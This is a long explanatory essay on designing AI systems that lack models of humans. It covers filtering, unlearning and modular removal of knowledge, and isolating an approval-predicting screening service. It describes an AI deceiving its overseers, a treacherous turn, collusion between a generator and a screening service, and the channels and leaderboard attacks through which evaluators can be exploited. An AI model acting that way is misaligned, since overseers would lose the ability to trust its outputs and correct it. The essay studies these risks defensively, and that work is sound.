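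Nobody can list all the wishes. The board wouldn't think to mention that a station entrance shouldn't open onto a motorway, or that the builders shouldn't close the only road to the hospital for two years. If there are 300 such unstated requirements and the generator has an independent 99% chance of meeting each one, it meets all of them only about 5% of the time. To do much better, it needs a good general sense of what people object to, which is a substantial human model.

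Taking a written objective literally is worse. A generator told only to minimise the average waiting time would settle all eight open questions by that standard, as if the instruction had contained all the information it needed. Shah prefers systems that treat instructions as evidence of what people want. He was also interested in systems that learn from the present state of the world, since people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves. An existing city, for example, reflects in many ways what its residents care about. But a system that can interpret this evidence has a human model too, even if nobody built one on purpose.

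Shah used similar reasoning against the audit argument in a 2021 discussion under *2019 Review*, which reports a vote on the best 2019 posts on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety work appears. A sandbox audit checks whether a design accords with people's preferences, but a system that deliberately produced such a design already had information about those preferences. Shah also thought that losing some independence in the audit mattered far less than getting the system right. That seems true of a generator that uses what it knows to make better networks, but it would not much reassure a board whose generator used the same knowledge to write better summaries.

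### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

In the *2019 Review* discussion, before he changed his mind about process-level feedback, Shah placed tasks on a spectrum by how much they require a system to predict people. Simple puzzles on which a program gives the feedback were at one end, and sales and marketing were at the other. He argued that a system that designs better transistors would mainly learn about transistors, even if a person were involved in training it.

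He supported this with a thought experiment. Suppose developers train a system on feedback from a simple program, then replace the program with a person who gives exactly the same feedback. The system receives the same signals, so it should have no more incentive to manipulate the person than the program. Garrabrant accepted this argument for the simple puzzles. He thought it worked there because a person who follows a mechanical procedure reveals almost nothing about how humans think, but he also thought that most useful feedback doesn't come from following such a procedure.

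Their later conversation focused on a method called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person solves a hard problem with the help of AI assistants, developers train a new model on what the person and the assistants do together, and the new model then assists with harder problems. Garrabrant asked Shah to suppose that people use IDA only to solve differential equations, and that nothing about how they solve them is peculiarly human. Even then, they would also have to oversee the assistants' reasoning, and this oversight would bring in far more information about people than the equations did.

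Shah agreed that there seems to be no correct, human-independent way to judge how somebody reached a result. This led him to offer made-up figures of a tenfold increase in human information for physics and 1% for marketing.

The two figures are consistent with process-level feedback adding the same amount of information about people to both systems. Suppose feedback on results gives the physics system 100 units of this information and the marketing system 90,000, since every sale records somebody's decision. If process-level feedback adds 900 units to each, the physics system's total rises tenfold to 1,000, while the marketing system's rises 1% to 90,900. Garrabrant suspected that even the extra 1% might bring a marketing system somewhat closer to manipulation.

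Developers can avoid this information by judging only results, but they then have less oversight. Neither Shah nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about IDA or debate without feedback on process. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Shah remarked that without such feedback, debate would be just a two-player game, like those DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing itself.

Christiano has illustrated the drawback with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and defends it with an argument that no physicist can follow. People can let the AI go ahead and see whether the machine works, or they can refuse and give up everything the AI could do that they don't understand. Trying it may be reasonable for an accelerator, if a failure would only waste money. A city that did the same with its transit network would wait years for the result and then have to accept it.

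Garrabrant also suggested that IDA, done properly, should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced the human overseers. An overseer contributes a careful way of breaking up problems, which aliens could also provide. He thought this might hold for physics. For a social problem, the aliens would have to keep asking humans how people behave. He admitted that he might be wrong about this, and Hobson objected that the aliens wouldn't understand English. If Garrabrant is right, some process-level feedback could be fairly harmless, provided the overseers follow a strict procedure.

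### Whether developers would accept the loss

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged in *Thoughts on Human Models* that human models seem difficult to avoid. Shah doubted that a system without them could compete. When another participant, Steve Byrnes, objected that an AI that can't interact with people would be uncompetitive, Shah agreed that it probably would be. He would also have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because copying human reasoning is so much easier than discovering how to reason from scratch. Christiano, commenting on the behaviorist genie, also doubted that people would give up so much usefulness.

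A reader of Bensinger's transcript asked why a company would use any of these methods instead of whatever gave the best results fastest and most cheaply. The reader added that regulators would struggle to write rules about such technical differences between training methods. Shah replied that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He guessed that Garrabrant would say any plan must include a hard step.

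Garrabrant suggested that AI development would have looked more like his approach if nobody had worried about safety, since researchers used to just try to solve problems. Shah thought developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant conceded this, and the industry's later reliance on human text and ratings supports Shah's view.

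Garrabrant's case for this work combines three claims: AI can do powerful scientific work without human models, doing so is safer, and such work would be enough to get the world past the danger from advanced AI. The work doesn't have to be likely to succeed for his case to hold. He thought the chance that all three claims were true was high enough to justify a lot of attention, especially since almost every concrete safety plan relied on modelling humans. Building AI with human models and building it without them also carry different kinds of risk, so a discovery that ruled out one approach might leave the other open.

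The value of pursuing the neglected path, which avoids human models, depends on how likely the usual path is to work. Suppose the neglected path has a 3% chance of working, independently of the usual one. If the usual path has a 60% chance, pursuing both raises the chance that at least one works to 61.2%. If the usual path has only a 10% chance, pursuing both raises it to 12.7%, an increase of more than a quarter. Shah trusted oversight much more than Garrabrant did, so they could agree that the neglected path would probably fail and still disagree about whether to work on it.

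Under *2019 Review*, Garrabrant blamed the idea's poor reception mainly on the lack of a viable alternative. As an illustration, he gave a plan he called unrealistic. Researchers would work out how to build a good and safe AI with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, others would build an AI that does science and engineering without human models, and use its plans to turn Jupiter into a computer. Then they would run the safe AI on it.

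Under this plan, the AI without human models only has to supply technology, such as better transistors or brain scanners, and people can bring in human values later by some safer method. Joe Collman, another participant in the conversation, doubted that superior technology would solve the second half of the problem, because whoever had it might be in charge of a world where AI was as dangerous as before. Hubinger had the same concern about STEM AI. Shah was slightly more interested in the approach after the conversation, but he still wouldn't have put resources into it.

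### Tasks with and without people in them

Predicting human approval doesn't conflict with excluding human models when the work isn't judged by anyone's approval. A city doesn't need a model of the board's opinions to check a proof, predict a protein's shape or calculate the stress in a tunnel lining. The generator doesn't need human models either, if developers can train it on the problem itself.

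Developers can divide many engineering projects into work that requires a model of humans and work that doesn't. A generator without human models could design the city's tunnels, calculate the energy its trains use and check that no two trains need the same platform at once. It could also build a timetable from a table of passenger counts, which contains some information about people but very little about how they judge a proposal. It couldn't decide whether night trains are worth higher fares. People have to judge that, and if the city wants a machine to predict their judgments for thousands of designs, the machine must model those people.

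In other tasks, such as teaching, therapy, negotiation and marketing, the result is a change in somebody's mind, so no protein database or proof checker can replace the person. An AI tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and the same knowledge would help it convince the pupil of something false.

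## Removing knowledge of humans and checking that it is gone

Developers could train a generator only on science and engineering problems, as in STEM AI. If they want the abilities of a general language model, they have to start with human text and take out the knowledge of people. They can filter that knowledge out of the training data, remove it from a finished model (*unlearning*), or guide it into a set of parameters that they can delete. Most tests of these methods have removed hazardous science to prevent misuse, which is a much narrower subject than the knowledge of people that a city would need to remove.

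### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out biology related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the weak version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and kept about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

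O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. When the models had to rate each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

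O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens is a small amount, about 0.06% of the original training data. They expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text than paying for the computing, since the biology dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Good text about people is easy to find, so a shortage of text would not stop anyone from teaching a generator psychology.

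A filter can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medicine this way while trying to keep biology. On medical text, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

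Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French, although its developers had trained it on English documents, because some of those documents contained a French phrase or sentence. Remarks about what somebody wanted or failed to notice are much more common in English text than French phrases are.

### Unlearning and confinement

Unlearning is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. Developers give a finished model extra training that makes it worse at the unwanted subject, but this often suppresses the knowledge without removing it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a well-known unlearning method on a model's knowledge of biology. The model then needed only 13 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model again, while a model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million.

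More recently, researchers have tried to make relearning harder. Training changes a parameter according to its *gradient*, which measures how much a small change in it would change the model's error. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a way to push selected parts of a network into a range where these gradients are close to zero, so that later training on the forbidden subject has little effect on those parts.

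Shilov and colleagues' own method instead confines the knowledge to parameters that can be removed. They reserved some of the parameters of a small model for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. Articles about biology could change only the reserved parameters. For articles known to be about something else, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on data from which a strict filter had removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

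Confinement works better than filtering when some text is mislabelled or unlabelled. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those parameters too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from that article.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects. They added a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. Text about virology, for example, passed through both the main network and the virology module. It always updated the module but updated the main network only some of the time (half the time in their main experiment). With general text, they sometimes switched on a random module so that the main network would work with or without it. Developers can then remove any combination of subjects by switching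 off modules, whereas filtering requires training a new model for each combination.

They tested models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modular model did about as well as separate models trained on filtered data, both at keeping subjects and losing them. In further tests with up to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost the removed subjects more completely.

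Their measure of ability compares each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When only half of the text had labels, the modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85. Confinement clearly worked better than filtering, but the modular model still had considerable ability in those subjects.

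A city that already had a general model would prefer not to train another. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for existing mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Developers use hazardous text to update only a set of removable experts. Meanwhile, they train the original experts on general text with the removable ones switched off, and the hazardous knowledge in the original experts is supposed to decay.

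Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation in their models would survive later training such as RLHF. This matters here because the main network could learn about reviewers again during RLHF, after developers had removed the psychology module.

### Why psychology is harder to remove

Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably stop models from producing it or make them harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data, but not on general tendencies. A filter could probably remove precise facts about people, such as the results of psychology experiments. But a model can learn from almost any office memo that readers skip long tables, and from novels how people respond to flattery.

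A filter strict enough to catch all this would leave very little text. Suppose 8% of documents reveal something about hazardous biology and 80% reveal something about how people think. Removing the biology documents would leave 92% of the data, but removing the documents about how people think would leave only 20%. Developers of large models would be reluctant to lose that much data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that using no filter can be the best choice even when the filters are meant to improve the data by removing poor text.

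Roland and colleagues also tested removing a subject that has a lot in common with the remaining text. From a set of children's stories, they removed those about deadlines and time limits. The modular model still scored 0.61 on such stories, and a filtered model scored 0.65. Presumably the other stories had taught the models most of what they needed, since stories about deadlines are also about characters who want something. Roland and colleagues warn that when a target ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be that no method can separate them cleanly.

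The most closely studied part of a human model is *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. In a typical test, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. To predict that Tom will look in the bowl first, a model has to keep Tom's belief separate from the keys' actual location. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that deliberate deception needs the same ability, because the deceiver has to intend someone to believe something false. Without theory of mind, a generator could not deliberately deceive the transport board. It could still learn to exploit the board's habits by trial and error, as GPT-2 did when it learned to copy sentences.

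The ability to distinguish facts from what somebody believes seems to have a location, at least in small models. *Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads", parts of a language model that help it make this distinction, and disabling them harms the ability. The heads form during ordinary training on text and appear in two different families of models.

Removing a model's theory of mind can also damage its other abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for theory-of-mind units in 20 models. They compared how units responded to stories about beliefs and to stories with a similar structure but no beliefs to track, such as one about an outdated printed bus schedule. They then disabled the units whose responses differed most, up to 1% of the total. The models got worse at theory of mind and at understanding what a speaker means beyond the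 literal words. In a further test on some of the models, disabling these units also harmed *entity tracking*, the ability to track which object is where. A transit generator needs this ability to follow which train is at which platform.

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. Disabling the units they found did only slightly more damage than disabling the same number of units that hardly responded to the difference. The gap was clear for only three of their eight ways of finding the units.

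Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed far fewer parameters, about 0.001% of them. The average score of Llama 3 8B on stories about beliefs fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. But the change seems to have damaged the models' ability to read text more than their knowledge of human psychology. Most of the models also got worse at general exam questions and at repeating text they had just received. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the mechanism that these models use to represent word order, and they found no such parameters in Jamba, a model without that mechanism. One version of Llama improved on one kind of false-belief question, from 87.5% to 96%, while its average score fell.

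A reader of Bensinger's transcript suggested a more modest aim. The AI might understand social life only as well as a five-year-old does, while its ability at physical tasks is left unlimited, or it might know one culture well and another badly. Either would leave it enough knowledge for some useful work. But most five-year-olds can answer the question about Tom's keys, and developers would still need a way to remove everything above that level.

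### Leakage

In 2021 Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about humans from an AI could prevent it from becoming a human simulator, which answers questions with what a person would believe instead of what is true. Training can produce a human simulator by reusing a human model that the AI already has. If the AI has no information about humans at all, there is no such model to reuse, and the problem disappears.

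Christiano doubted that anyone could achieve this, because the things people make reveal how they think. Even if the transit generator received only maps, costs and timetables, the old timetables would show when people sleep, and the station plans would show how far they are willing to walk. The task description reveals even more. For example, an instruction to put the average waiting time on the first page of the summary reveals which number the board cares about.

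These leaks favour the wrong kind of answer, because a model that simulates people can use any information about them, however slight, while one that reports the truth may not benefit from it. Christiano thought training might then produce something between the two. A moderate amount of leakage might be fine, but he was uncomfortable with it.

A model can also become something like a human simulator in a second way, which hiding information doesn't prevent. It might use the observations to work out how people would picture the situation, then answer from that picture. People's answers during training already contain enough information for this, because they show how people see the world. If the city trains a system on the board's answers, it can't hide the board from that system.

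Hiding particular facts is difficult even when no training document states them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added errors to the distances. No single document identified City 50337, but together they implied that it was Paris. The trained model could often name the city, its country or a food eaten there, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing. In other tasks, models could state how biased a coin was after training on individual tosses, or define a function after training on pairs of inputs and outputs.

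The models often failed, especially on complicated functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task that both attempted. Later work has found similar inferences about behaviour and sources. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose the risky option repeatedly and could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that absorb more from sources whose statements are supported by the rest of the training data. A generator trained on many planning reports might likewise infer which officials' reports the board tends to trust.

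However, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris from many texts in its training data, so it only had to connect a new name to the city. The experiment is strong evidence that removing one fact fails when the model still has all the related facts, but weaker evidence that a model with no concept of a person could form one from timetables.

Models can also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They prompted one model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained another model on the rest, and the second model sometimes showed a preference for cats too. If a city trained its generator on figures produced by an ordinary language model, the generator might also acquire some of that model's traits.

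This channel now looks less dependable than it did at first. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. The effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model and disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. The effect in the openly available models also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the instructions it had seen during training. These experiments transfer a preference for an animal that both models already know, which is much less than a working knowledge of human psychology.

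Christiano objected more broadly that this is security through obscurity, because the system's safety would depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden while the system became better at working them out. He preferred to make the training process itself hard to predict by including other AI systems, which can grow more capable along with the model. Cryptographers similarly rely on a secret key and assume that everyone knows the method. He concluded that hiding information probably wasn't a good approach, and wanted methods that work even if the AI has a good model of humans. Still, hiding information would defeat his particular arguments for why the problem is hard, so he could imagine returning to it if everything else failed.

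### Testing for absent knowledge

Developers who believe they have removed the generator's knowledge of people could test it for theory of mind. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) proposes measuring theory of mind as part of safety evaluation, and reports that it had improved less than reading comprehension in a series of open models. A high score would suggest that some knowledge of people remains. A low score is harder to interpret because small changes in a test's format can make a model fail (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The same survey reports that a model's internal representations of other people's beliefs also change with wording that shouldn't matter.

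A model's statements about minds are also a poor guide to what it knows about them. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that models with safety training are less likely than people to attribute minds to animals. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers disabled the effects of safety training and found no significant change in theory-of-mind scores. The training had therefore changed the models' statements about minds but left their ability to reason about minds largely intact.

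Researchers who remove knowledge of biology from a model have a better test. They train the model on biology and see how quickly it catches up with an ordinary model. Fast relearning, which Shilov and colleagues saw after unlearning, suggests that the knowledge was still there. But to know what counts as fast, researchers need a comparable model that never had the knowledge. For psychology, this would have to be a capable language model that had learned nothing about people, and developers who had one could use it as the generator. O'Brien and colleagues add that such tests show only a minimum for what an attacker could recover, since someone may find a better method.

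Developers might instead look inside the model. The discussion under Christiano's proposal describes this as a game in which an examiner tries to extract forbidden facts from the model's internal states, and developers train the model until the examiner fails. This works only if the examiner doesn't already know the facts, because otherwise it can answer correctly without looking at the model.

The game works well for facts that vary from case to case. Suppose the engineers train a generator on many fictitious cities, and toss a coin for each one to decide whether its board judges networks mainly by average waiting time or by construction cost. The examiner sees only the generator's internal states. Guessing would identify the right kind of board 50% of the time, so an examiner that does no better has found nothing. If it is right 90% of the time for both kinds of board, the states contain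 at least 0.53 bits of information about the coin toss, out of a possible 1 bit. Garrabrant's comparison with credit scoring works the same way, since the examiner can't know an applicant's race in advance.

If all boards share a trait, such as skipping long tables, the examiner can learn it once and give the right answer every time, whether or not the generator knows it. To test for such knowledge in the same way, developers would have to repeat the whole training process in worlds where people were different. They could instead give the examiner too little time or computing power to learn about humans by itself, but the generator might hold the knowledge in a form that such a weak examiner couldn't read.

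### Ignorance that does not last

Even perfect removal only ensures that a model lacks the knowledge when training ends. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well because they could use the passages for information they had never learned. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, made the passages much less useful. But it failed when the researchers also trained the models on biology.

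A transit generator would receive passages like this in its normal work. It needs information about why residents rejected the last network, and the meeting minutes that contain it may also show which charts the board liked and which pages nobody read. The city could withhold the minutes, but it would then get the same complaints again.

A more capable system might not need anyone to give it the minutes. In Bensinger's transcript, Shah pointed out that a system far smarter than humans, with goals of its own, could quickly learn about people by itself. He feared that it might then carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it can successfully act against its overseers. At that level of capability, he was much more afraid of STEM AI than of a system trained with human oversight, because developers could at least hope that oversight had taught the latter to try to do what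 people want.

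## Isolating the service that predicts approval

A generator with no model of people can't predict the board's approval, so the isolated design uses a separate screening service to predict it and sends as little information as possible back to the generator. The design may also help a city whose generator was trained on human text. That training gives the generator a lot of information about people in general, but possibly none about this particular board or the predictor's errors.

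### One night in the isolated design

The engineers give the generator a map of the city, a table of passenger counts, a budget and the technical limits. It produces two thousand networks overnight. A separate simulator predicts the effects of each network, including when the last trains would leave and which cellars a tunnel would flood, and records them in a standard form. Because the generator doesn't fill in the form, it can't use flattering descriptions to make a bad network sound good.

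The screening service reads each form and sends the engineers only a verdict of pass, reject or doubtful. Nothing goes to the generator. The service keeps no memory from one network to the next. The engineers set the threshold so high that only about ten networks pass.

The board reads those ten and the doubtful ones. It also reads a random sample of the rejected ones to check whether the service is rejecting good work. If the board would have preferred 5% of the rejected networks to the ones that passed, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of that 5%.

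The wall relies on Drexler's principle that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however the components encode their messages. Inference can extend what a system knows, but only within limits, since no system could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Drexler also notes that digital systems make it easy to separate performing a task from learning from it, which is why the service can work without a memory. He also proposed asking people about doubtful cases and dropping designs they would plainly hate.

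The wall is an inference from these ideas, and it applies Drexler's principle about boundaries more strictly than he does. He sees no harm in a generator that contains knowledge about people, and such knowledge would enter his own sketch of automated engineering at several points. The design system scores its candidates against constraints, including unstated ones, and then tries again. It stores new designs in a shared library for later use, and experience with finished products informs the next designs.

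A generator and a screening service might also collude against the people they work for. For instance, the generator might mark its designs in a way the service recognised. Drexler thinks such collusion is easy to prevent. It is most likely when there are few systems, when they are similar, when they interact repeatedly and can observe each other's actions, and when the scheme works even if some of them don't join. One generator and one service that share a base model and handle two thousand networks a night come uncomfortably close to meeting these conditions. Drexler would use several different generators and critics, any one of which could expose a bad proposal, and would give each only the information its task requires.

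### What can cross the boundary

If the city builds both systems from the same language model, the most obvious leak exists before the first night. Training the service separately on the board's votes, rather than training a single network to do both jobs, at least keeps knowledge of this board within the service.

The generator receives the most information about the board's preferences if engineers train it on the service's scores. The service is then a reward model, and every score moves the generator's parameters toward whatever the board likes, including what it approves by mistake. This defeats the purpose of isolating the service. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant call this kind of pressure in-loop optimisation. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 this way.

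A generator can also learn from verdicts without being trained. If the engineers put last night's verdicts in its input, it can compare the networks that passed with those that failed and adjust its output.

Reusing accepted designs is easier to overlook, because no verdict crosses the boundary. In the earlier example, the board liked 180 good networks and 360 bad ones out of two thousand. If the engineers train the generator on those 540 until it imitates them perfectly, a third of its next two thousand networks will be good, up from a tenth, so the engineers will think the training worked. But the rest will be bad networks of the kind the board likes, and the board will approve all two thousand, so its approval will no longer distinguish good networks from bad ones. Data can also transfer traits less visibly, as in the experiments on subliminal learning, but here the ordinary content of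 the designs is enough to teach the generator what the board likes.

The last channel is the engineers, who rebuild the generator until its designs pass the screen. Nobody has given the generator any information about the board, but the engineers keep the version whose designs pass. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. Drexler similarly observes that learning algorithms in effect compete for their developers' approval, because developers keep some and discard others.

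Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about the outer loop because it puts weaker and less frequent pressure on the system. A training run might use a million scores, while a team of engineers might rebuild a generator twenty times. Assuming so few rebuilds was safer in 2019. An AI agent told to make the generator pass could now try hundreds of versions in a night. The agent would probably also be a language model, so a system that knows a lot about people would be choosing the changes. To keep the outer loop weak, a city has to limit the number of rebuilds, whether engineers or AI agents do them.

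The engineers could test for leaks by planting a harmless secret in the service. They toss a coin to decide whether the service will slightly favour networks with an even or an odd number of lines. Information about the result can reach the generator only through a leak. If 60% of the generator's two thousand networks later have the favoured kind of number, up from half before, the service is leaking information. This test resembles the earlier one with fictitious boards, but it needs no access to the generator's internal states. It can miss a leak that carries other information.

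### How much the verdicts reveal

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so N verdicts carry at most N bits. They carry fewer if the results are predictable. If it is known that exactly ten of two thousand networks will pass, for example, the verdicts carry at most about 88 bits, which is log₂ of the number of ways to choose the ten.

| What the generator receives after a night's work | Most it can learn, in bits |
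|---|---|
| A score for each network, to the nearest percent | 13,300 |
| Pass or reject for each, with any number of passes | 2,000 |
| Pass or reject for each, with exactly ten passes | 88 |
| One verdict on the whole batch | 1 |

These limits hold however capable the generator is, but 88 bits is a lot if it already has good hypotheses. Picking out one habit from a list of 1,024 takes only 10 bits, and a generator with information about committees could draw up such a list. A generator without the concept of a committee would have much more trouble interpreting the same verdicts, so the limit protects best when the generator starts with little information about committees.

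Statisticians have studied a closely related problem. Researchers who build a predictor hold back some of their data to test it. The first test is fair, but if they keep changing the predictor in response to the results and retesting it on the same data, they gradually fit it to chance patterns in that data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They created 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, and held back half of them. They then simulated an analyst who kept only the columns that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, took the 500 strongest, and let them vote on each label. The true accuracy of any such predictor is 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-back records.

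Dwork and colleagues also give a simple bound on the damage. After k bits of test results have come back, there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, and so at most 2^k next steps the analyst could have chosen. If each of these steps had a probability of at most b of passing by accident on fresh data, the chosen step now has a probability of at most 2^k × b. If b is one in a billion, the bound is about one in a thousand after 20 yes-or-no answers, and after 30 it exceeds one and guarantees nothing. The actual probability may be much lower, but nobody can rely on that.

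The same counting suggests a way to make a test last longer. In one of their methods, the analyst may ask many questions but must stop after a fixed number of failures. This helps because expected successes reveal very little. If the engineers run 100 checks on versions of the generator and stop for good at the third failure, there are about 167,000 possible sequences of results, so the results reveal at most about 17 bits instead of 100.

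Competitions have the same problem on a larger scale. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, shows entrants their scores on a hidden test set while the contest is still running. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill. The entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, a thousand sets of guesses would produce an entry that appears to be right about 61% of the time but would be right only half the time on new labels.

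Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, Blum and Hardt's formula shows that the history of two thousand entries can be encoded in at most about 195 bits. Under the ordinary system, the error from this attack grows with the square root of the number of entries, while the Ladder's worst error grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of hidden data must grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. A city that let twenty companies test their generators on one service would have to assume the companies might share what they learned.

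Tests can stay reliable for longer than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable entries and found little sign of overfitting. They suggest that entrants who only check whether they have clearly improved are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

This applies most directly to the engineers who build the screening service and test it on votes they have held back. If a transport board has cast only 400 votes, a hundred random guesses would do as much damage as a thousand do with 4,000 labels. The engineers can repair that damage by collecting new votes. But the board's steady habits, such as trusting a good average waiting time, will appear in the new votes too, so a generator that has learned those habits keeps its advantage however often the engineers replace the service.

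### Selection without learning

Suppose every channel is closed and the generator learns nothing at all. The service still selects, and selection alone favours errors that look good.

Suppose a network's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed across networks, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 networks is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so it scores about 3.5, of which half is quality and half is error. The ten best of 2,000 average about 4.1, again half error. Selecting the highest scores favors networks with large positive errors as well as high quality, even though the generator did not optimize for approval.

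Selection is still worth doing here because the chosen network has a quality of 1.8, compared with 0 for a network picked at random. But it would be a mistake to believe that the chosen network's quality is 3.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for normal distributions, the excess score divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), a fifth of the excess is quality. The highest-scoring of 100 then scores 5.6 but has a quality of only 1.1.

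Part of the error comes from the predictor and part from the board, and the board can detect only the predictor's part when it later reviews the network. Suppose the score is the sum of the network's quality, the board's misjudgement of that quality, and the predictor's error about the board, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 networks scores 4.3, with about 1.4 from each of the three terms. When the board reads that network, it will judge it to be worth 2.9 and notice that the prediction was too high, but it can't tell that half of the 2.9 is its own misjudgement.

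### When extreme errors are common

With normal errors, a stricter bar always yields better networks on average, but this can fail if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the service judges quality perfectly, except that one network in a thousand has a quirk that adds 10 points to its score. The highest-scoring of 10 networks has an average quality of 1.5. With 100 networks, the average rises to 2.3, because there is less than a 10% chance that any of them has the quirk. With 2,000 networks, there is an 86% chance that at least one has the quirk, and such a network gets the highest score however poor it is. The average quality of the highest-scoring network therefore falls to 0.9.

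An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. A wider search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of the selected networks returns to that of an unselected network as the required score rises without limit. A very high score is then almost certainly due to one huge error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising with the required score.

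They also considered the kind of drift penalty that OpenAI used with GPT-2. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift by very rarely producing an extremely overrated answer. So the penalty doesn't guarantee a good result.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed on most of their tests, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, and a chatbot would practically never have written it by chance. This is mildly good news for the isolated design, where nothing searches for the service's quirks. But Kwa and colleagues think that quality and error are probably not independent in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

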